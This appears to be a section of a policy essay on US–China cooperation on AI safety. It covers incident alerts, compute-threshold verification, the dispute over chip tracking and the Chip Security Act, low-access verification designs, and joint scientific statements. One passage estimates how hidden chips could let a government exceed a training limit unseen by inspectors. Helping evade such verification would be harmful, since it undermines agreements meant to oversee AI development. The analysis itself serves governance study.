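A bare warning would reveal nothing about compute, because it would only need to identify the affected systems and state that the intrusion was unintended. A full investigation would reveal more, including how many copies of the model were running, on which chips and in which country. That could be a serious problem for a Chinese company. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand,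 and said, "This cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If an accident began on such chips, an honest report might give Washington evidence that somebody had broken its export rules. The two governments could leave hardware out of the reporting format, but then the recipient might not know which data centre to ask to shut the system down.

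If a jointly tested model runs on the developer's own machines, the speed of its answers gives clues about its size and the chips behind it, even if nobody asks about compute. If it runs elsewhere, the developer has to give up control of the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep the test questions private. Similar methods might protect the model, but both sides would still have to trust the hardware.

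In a more modest version, each country would test its own models by an agreed method and report only whether they crossed a danger threshold. This would protect the weights and most of the weapons knowledge. But each government would depend on the other's honesty, which brings back the problem of verification.

### Why verification usually involves chips

Many proposals for an international agreement on AI would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, describes the basic method. The parties set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, decide which types of chip count towards it, and check all computing power above it.

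A rough calculation shows why they would need to find nearly all the chips. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The number of chips needed to reach the limit is:

chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × training time in seconds)

A developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach the limit in 90 days, but could reach it in under ten months with 10,000 hidden chips. A government that hid a modest share of its chips could therefore break the agreement while inspectors watched the rest.

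Verifiers would have to check what the chips are computing as well as find them. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of forbidden material, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Researchers have therefore proposed building checks into the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a design that would let a chip run only the work that a verifier had approved. The verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms to know what it was approving.

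Verification is therefore a promising area for cooperation that depends on some of the most heavily securitized goods in the supply chain. The low-risk rating from Bucknall and colleagues covers joint research on verification methods. Using those methods would require each government to declare its chips, and Washington could use a complete Chinese list to identify chips that had reached China illegally. China probably has some such chips. At the December hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Beijing would want a guarantee that Washington would not use the list for enforcement.

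Export control and the verification of international agreements also overlap in the research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses a report that proposed on-chip controls mainly to strengthen American export controls, but also to verify international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* includes export controls among the means of enforcing an agreement, and leaves aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that have dominated the argument over tracking chips.

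### The dispute over tracking chips

In May 2025, eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require companies such as Nvidia to include location-verification technology in their AI chips before exporting them.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, the chip that Washington had allowed it to sell to China again about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also cited the American lawmakers' demand for tracking, but published no evidence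 that the H20 contained either function.

Nvidia denied that it did. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company compared a remote off switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. But Nvidia did not object to monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to.

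The argument mixed up three functions: reporting where a chip is, switching it off, and letting an outsider read its data. The American bill is about location. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would accept periodic site visits instead of an electronic signal. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. A Chinese buyer has the opposite worry, that a chip might do more than report its location, and has no easy way to check.

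Americans also disagree about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, claimed Nvidia staff had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

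Nvidia's own decisions are better evidence than any of these statements. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Locating cooperative customers' chips is evidently practical, though catching a smuggler who tampers with the software is harder.

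Three days later, Scott approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, but Congress still had to pass the package. At the hearing that day, Scott described AI as a race the country had to win to preserve "our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". This is much closer to survival language than the wording of the 2022 chip rules. Beijing had already objected to the three measures in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

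A location signal designed to catch smugglers could also help verify an agreement that protected both countries. China's regulator first encountered the idea as an American enforcement measure and cited it as a reason for suspicion. To that extent, the supply-chain dispute has made a useful safety tool harder to share. But a government has good reason to distrust any chip that a rival might be able to switch off. Beijing was also trying to reduce its dependence on American chips, and doubts about the H20 served that purpose.

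### Checks that need less access to hardware

Some designs avoid part of this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification. Only one relies on security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Several layers would need new research, and the paper warns that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

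Bucknall and colleagues note that some designs for separate devices work independently of the chip's specification, so neither side would have to explain how its chips are built. A Chinese data centre with Huawei chips could in principle use the same device as an American one with Nvidia chips.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit foreign inspectors' physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks. But if the verifiers could not confidently rule out prohibited work on some chips, the owner would have to turn them off. Neither government is likely to accept that for data centres its economy depends on.

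Other methods need no access to chips. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show that a reported test result came from a particular model without handing the model over. Watermarks can help identify AI-generated text or images. Both could be useful, but they check narrower claims, and a proof about a declared model doesn't help find a secret one. Whistleblowers might reveal a secret training run, though an employee who told a foreign government about it could face prosecution for espionage in either country.

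Verifiers can generally confirm less when they have less access to hardware. The United States and China could still develop verification methods together before deciding how far to use them. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit that experiment with helping to advance arms-control agreements. An AI version could use older chips that China can already buy freely, which would reveal little about either country's best hardware. The engineers involved would still need to know what American export rules allowed them to discuss, since the exception for standards work excludes most controlled technology.

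### What scientists from both countries have agreed on

Chinese and Western scientists have jointly endorsed some of this work. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024, they named verification as a subject for international research and called for dedicated funds. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities followed in May 2025, after a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China. It covers how to assess AI risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. It also suggests that rivals could share some verification methods and risk-management standards, much as Boeing and Airbus share air safety information.

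The conference took place in April 2025, when both governments were adding controls on chips and minerals. Despite the worsening dispute, specialists from both countries agreed on a detailed list of technical problems.

These texts are not fully independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann contributed to both the Singapore Consensus and the assessment by Bucknall and colleagues. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, employed two of the assessment's other authors. All three sources recommend verification research, but their agreement partly reflects the views of one network of people who favour cooperation.

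These statements are also poor evidence of what governments would do. The scientists signed as individuals, and those who thought cooperation unwise had little reason to attend. Drafters could leave out whatever the participants disagreed about, and nobody had to hand over an unpublished test or a list of chips. Chinese participants may have needed at least tacit permission to take part. That would suggest some official tolerance of the subject, but a government can tolerate a conference much more easily than it can open a data centre to a rival.

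Governments have given more direct support to joint reviews of published research. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. Such reviews involve no exchange of secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues classify them as a kind of protocol work.

The official agenda only partly matches the experts' advice. The alert channel that Bessent described in November 2026 is in the lowest-risk category, and RAND favours cooperation on incident reporting, as do Bucknall and colleagues. He also described sharing methods for testing models, which both consider riskier. He announced nothing on verification research, which the scientists in Venice and Singapore supported.
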